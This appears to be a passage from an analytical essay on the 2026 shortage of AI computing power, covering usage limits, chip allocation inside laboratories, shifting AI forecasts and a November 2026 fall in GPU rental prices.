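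These ranges are too wide to tell when a shortage would begin. If everyone sent short requests and demand was at the low end, capacity would be 100 times demand and would be sufficient for more than four years. With requests of 25,000 tokens and demand at the high end, it would be sufficient for between four and five months. For the longest requests, demand could already be eight times capacity. Epoch also cautions that better methods could let smaller models do the same work. Its estimate is most useful for explaining why long software tasks put so much pressure on the supply.

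Anthropic's customers noticed the shortage of computing power first. In late March, some heavy users of Claude reached a five-hour usage limit in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. The company told subscribers they would use their allowance faster at busy times, and it stopped some outside programs from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reports that Anthropic's service was down for an average of about 30 minutes a day in April. GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, stopped accepting new subscriptions on 20 April.

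Lennart Heim, who studies computing power and AI policy, told Scientific American that companies preferred usage limits to higher prices because limits let everyone keep using the product. He said flat subscriptions cause trouble because a person who uses AI ten times as much costs the provider about ten times as much, whereas the same increase in email use costs little more. If usage per person and the number of users both grow tenfold, the company needs close to 100 times the computing power.

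In March, OpenAI shut Sora, which generated videos, to free computing power for more profitable uses, according to The Economist. Meanwhile, the number of developers using Codex, its coding assistant, had risen to four million a week. Sora might have closed anyway if it was losing money, but the shortage made it harder to justify keeping, because the chips it used couldn't serve programmers. During a shortage, companies may close a popular product because another one earns more per chip, whereas in a winter they close products that few people want to pay for.

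量子位 reports that Anthropic raised the limits on its coding tool in May, when it agreed to rent more than 300 megawatts of capacity from SpaceX, with about 220,000 Nvidia chips. This fits the prediction that work resumes quickly after a shortage if the teams still exist.

The computing shortage of 2026 arose because demand grew faster than supply, though supply was also growing very fast. Anthropic never had less computing power than before. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. The world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If a war or an earthquake stopped chip production, laboratories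 would have to make do with the chips they had, and the shortage would be much worse than in 2026.

### Who gets the chips inside a laboratory

Google makes its own AI chips but still could not give its researchers as many as they wanted, partly because it sells or rents much of its capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Meta. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* quotes Demis Hassabis, then head of its laboratory Google DeepMind, saying that researchers "need a lot of chips" to test new ideas at a large enough scale.

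In the summer of 2025 Andrew Dai, then a researcher at Google, photographed a board game and asked the company's Gemini model who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could tell. He wanted to work on the problem but soon concluded that he would never get enough computing power for it at Google, according to The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026). Ideas like his are the most likely to be dropped in a shortage, because they compete for computing power with products that already have customers. The dropped ideas are hard to count because researchers don't publish papers about experiments they couldn't run.

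Even famous researchers lost computing power to other projects. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal to bring back Noam Shazeer, whose earlier work DeepSeek built on. Less than two years later he told one of his teams that Google had cut its computing allocation in favour of another project, and shortly afterwards he left for OpenAI. Clark, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley*, use his case to show how bitter these disputes have become. The timing suggests that the cut influenced his decision, though he had also left Google in 2021 to start a company.

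His move fits the earlier prediction that people go where the chips are during a shortage. He stayed in AI, whereas many people who lost jobs or grants in the late 1980s had no other AI laboratory to go to. One departure is weak evidence, but rival companies would be unlikely to compete for people who had just lost their resources during an AI winter.

The shortage is a less convincing explanation for the change of leadership at DeepMind. Hassabis stepped aside as its head in August 2026, and 量子位 writes that long frustration over computing power played some part. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), based on interviews with seven people familiar with Gemini's development, links the reorganisation to Google's effort to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Google had delayed its next main model by two months because the model still did worse than rivals at tasks such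 as coding. Those rivals were also short of chips, so the shortage alone is a poor explanation for Google's lag.

Scarcity also made managers more powerful. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, sometimes stepped in to move computing power to projects he thought important. When executives make these decisions, a researcher with an unusual idea has to persuade one of them, much as early AI researchers had to persuade a handful of rich sponsors. Even so, Heim cited reports that about 60% of laboratories' computing power still went to research and development rather than to serving customers.

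Start-ups had fewer options. Some cloud companies wanted contracts lasting several years and up to 30% of the price in advance, according to 量子位. A $10 million contract could therefore require $3 million before any experiments were run. Investors began to offer access to chips along with money, and in July the start-up programme Y Combinator set up a group of chips for its own companies. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that firms that rented computing power and resold it had started to buy chips themselves.

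### Forecasts during the shortage

Several prominent forecasters raised their expectations during the shortage, whereas a winter lowers them. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, published its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" in November 2026. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

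The forecasters' main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. If AI can do more of the experiment design and coding, a laboratory may progress faster even while its researchers wait for chips. The forecasters did not isolate the effect of the shortage, so their dates might have been even earlier without it. But the update shows that a shortage does not necessarily make well-informed people doubt the technology, as long as they keep seeing results.

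Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's "'I was seriously wrong'" (November 2026). In April and May, when the usage limits were in the news, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outdo very good professionals in every mainly non-physical job. The median expert said 2050, assuming it happens this century. That is a much broader milestone than automating AI research, so the gap between the forecasts is smaller than it looks from the dates.

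Lenders were more nervous than forecasters. In *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips*, Hoffman (2026) wrote in October that fear was growing noticeably among those financing the boom. If they lent less out of fear, construction could slow even while forecasters were predicting earlier dates.

### The fall in chip rents in November 2026

In November, rents for some of the newest chips began to fall. SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 dropped 10% in a month, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), published on 6 December. This was the first monthly fall on record for most of these contracts. Liquid Compute's index shows the B300's rent falling 7% from the end of October, to $7.19 an hour.

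In the week to 28 November, rent for the B300 fell 5.7% while rents for the older B200, the H100 and the H200 rose, the B200's by 4.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The B300's premium over the B200 shrank from about 27% to 14% that week. Liquid Compute also shows the B300 getting cheaper, but EconoTimes' figure of $10.85 an hour is about 50% higher than Liquid Compute's, so the indexes must be measuring different contracts.

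SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to new supply. For most of 2026, large laboratories and cloud companies had reserved nearly all new chips under five-year contracts, leaving very few for anyone who wanted a shorter contract. Then three new sources appeared at about the same time. Nvidia and its partners were preparing more than 600 megawatts, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX was building 3 gigawatts and planned to rent out capacity on short terms. The new rule on Chinese access left about 300 megawatts abroad in need of other tenants.

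That last source is hard to classify. A start-up in California sees it as extra supply, but a data centre in Malaysia has lost its best customers. In an ordinary market that loss would count as a fall in demand, but here the American government had stopped the Chinese companies from renting. They had not lost faith in AI or decided that they needed fewer chips, so this part of the fall does not point to a winter.

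Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, offered another explanation, that the market had split. He said rents were falling for groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer and rising, sometimes significantly, for larger groups with fast links, which companies need for training. SpaceX's average rent per chip was also going up, he said, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk rents out chips, so he benefits if customers expect higher prices. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reports instead that SpaceX was cutting rents and that Anthropic was handing chips back. Both could be true if SpaceX cut prices for small groups and raised them for large ones, but neither source gives enough figures to check.

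Some signs point to weaker demand. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus that is testing the belief that demand for chips is unlimited. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said chipmakers projected more chips than his company expected to use. Spending on large AI models grew 8% in November, down from 40% in October, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026).

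But that slowdown came from falling prices. Customers used 79% more tokens than in October and paid 39% less for each one on average. This is still not entirely reassuring for companies that rent out chips, because the extra use would have required up to 79% more chips if AI companies were just accepting lower profits, but only about 9% more if tokens got cheaper because each one needed 39% less computing.

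New supply is the best explanation for most of the fall so far, and Musk's split market helps explain why rents for different chips moved in opposite directions. One month is too short to rule out weaker demand. Contracts starting in early 2027 will be a better test, because buyers can already reserve groups of 20,000 GB300s for use from February. If those chips are rented at a somewhat lower price, the market will have moved from shortage towards normal trading. If they sit unrented while customers also start using AI less, the lenders' fears will look much more justified.
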